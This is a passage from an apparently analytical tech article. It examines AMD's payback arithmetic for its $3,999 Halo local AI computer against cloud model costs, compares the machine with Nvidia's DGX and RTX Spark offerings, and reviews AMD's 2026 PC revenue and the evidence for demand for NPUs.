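- The equivalent cloud service costs about $750 a month.
- The Halo works eight hours a day at the speeds on AMD's product page, so in a month it could generate 31 million tokens or process 385 million input tokens.

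The arithmetic is correct:

$3,999 ÷ ($750 − $16.20) = 5.4 months

AMD's electricity estimate slightly overstates the cost of running its own product. Running at 150 watts around the clock for 30 days uses 108 kilowatt-hours, which costs $16.20 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Running it eight hours a day would cost $5.40.

The $750 is harder to justify. The machine cannot process input and generate output at full speed at the same time, so it cannot reach both monthly token totals in the same month. At the Claude Sonnet 4.5 prices on AMD's product page, a full month of output would cost about $467 and a full month of input about $1,156. The bill would be $750 if the machine spent roughly 60 percent of its working time generating output.

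More importantly, a developer who is satisfied with an open model could also rent that model from a cloud company, often for much less than Claude. The table changes only the monthly cloud bill and keeps AMD's other assumptions:

| Cloud bill for the same work | Time for the Halo to pay for itself |
|---|---|
| $750 a month, AMD's figure | 5.4 months |
| $375 a month | 11 months |
| $150 a month | 30 months |
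| $127 a month | 36 months |
| $75 a month | 68 months |

Over the three years AMD uses for its comparison, the Halo saves money only if the cloud bill would exceed $127 a month, about a sixth of AMD's figure. Running a small open model in the cloud could plausibly be that much cheaper, so the choice of cloud model can determine whether the Halo saves money.

The best argument for AMD is that agents use many more tokens than people chatting with a model. GamesBeat cites Shrout's estimate of four to 15 times as many. A Halo running around the clock would replace three times as much cloud use as in AMD's example and pay for itself in less than two months. But its speed limits how much work it can take over, so an agent that needs quick answers, or several agents running at once, may still need the cloud.

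A cheaper local computer also pays for itself sooner. Under AMD's assumptions and at the same speed, the $2,799 Bosgame would take 3.8 months and the 192 GB Halo about ten, unless the Halo's extra memory let it replace a more expensive cloud model. AMD's calculation therefore supports running models locally on a busy machine more strongly than it supports buying AMD's own computer.

### Nvidia's Windows computers

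The Halo runs Windows, which still distinguishes it from DGX Spark. The 64 GB DGX Spark that Nvidia announced in October also runs Nvidia's version of Linux.

Nvidia announced its RTX Spark platform for Windows PCs at the Computex trade show in 2026, so Windows support is no longer a difference between AMD and Nvidia as companies. Tom's Hardware lists the platform's memory capacity as 128 GB, the same as the first Halo's. Buyers who want Windows and enough memory for a large AI model can therefore consider both companies.

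AMD keeps two narrower advantages. The Halo's x86 processor is the type that most existing Windows programs, drivers and games were written for, and the newer Halo offers 192 GB of memory. However, developers who depend on CUDA can now choose Nvidia without giving up Windows.

Buyers could still choose between the Halo and Nvidia's RTX Spark computers on price. Both need the same scarce memory, so Nvidia's entry into Windows PCs does not guarantee a cheaper alternative.

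### AMD's PC revenue

AMD reports revenue from PC processors under the name "client". It reached a record $10.6 billion in 2025, which AMD attributed to a larger share of the market's revenue and a "richer product mix", meaning that customers bought more of its expensive chips. The 2026 figures come from AMD for the first two quarters and Blackwood (2026), in *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*, for the third:

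| Quarter of 2026 | Client revenue | Change from a year earlier | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2.9 billion | +26% | Demand for Ryzen processors and gains in market share |
| Second | $3.1 billion | +23% | Demand for Ryzen processors |
| Third | $2.95 billion | +7% | Ryzen laptop processors |

AMD's client revenue stayed close to $3 billion in every quarter of 2026. Its year-over-year growth rate fell largely because revenue had risen steadily through the 2025 quarters used for comparison. Over the first nine months, client revenue was about 18 percent higher than a year earlier.

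These totals include desktop chips for gamers and older laptop chips as well as the products from CES. AMD doesn't give separate sales for Ryzen AI 400, Ryzen AI Max+ or the Halo, so although its PC business did well in a difficult year, it's unclear how much the new AI products contributed.

The outlook is worse. Kovar (2026) reports in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that Lisa Su told analysts in November that "PC sell-through slowed late in the quarter" because memory and other components cost more. Sell-through means sales to the final customer. AMD earns its money earlier, when it sells chips to computer makers and distributors, so a slowdown in sell-through can take time to affect its revenue. AMD is planning for worldwide PC shipments to fall by at least 10 percent in 2027, although Su expects AMD to do better than the market.

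### Sales of NPUs and demand for them

AI PC sales are a poor measure of demand for NPUs, because every Ryzen AI 400 laptop counts as an AI PC whether or not its owner uses the NPU. Omdia expected AI PCs to reach 55 percent of shipments in 2026, but that share can rise while total sales fall, as older chips without NPUs are phased out. IDC's estimate of a 2.3 percent share for Copilot+ PCs in early 2025 didn't prove that people disliked the features, because few suitable models were available and many cost more than ordinary laptops.

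The HX 470 and HX 475 would make a better test because they differ only in the NPU. If a manufacturer sold the same laptop with either chip, the difference in price and sales would show whether buyers value the extra NPU speed. To learn whether buyers value having an NPU at all, researchers would need to ask them which features decided their purchase, then measure how often they used those features.

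In her comments about memory, Su said she expects consumers to be particularly sensitive to higher PC prices. If many people urgently wanted local AI, some would presumably pay the increase, but the slowdown suggests too few did to offset the effect on sales. This is weak evidence of low demand for local AI, because people can want a feature and still be unable to afford it.

The Halo is a clearer sign of demand for local AI, since few people would pay $3,999 for it just to browse the web. Micro Center's chief executive, Rick Mershad, told AMD that more customers want to run large models on their own computers, but he was promoting the machine and gave no sales figures. Nvidia also decided to offer a 64 GB Spark, which suggests that some developers want a local AI computer but cannot justify paying for 128 GB.

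That demand is mainly for a big GPU with a lot of memory. Someone who buys a Halo to run GPT-OSS 120B through llama.cpp may never use its 50 TOPS NPU.
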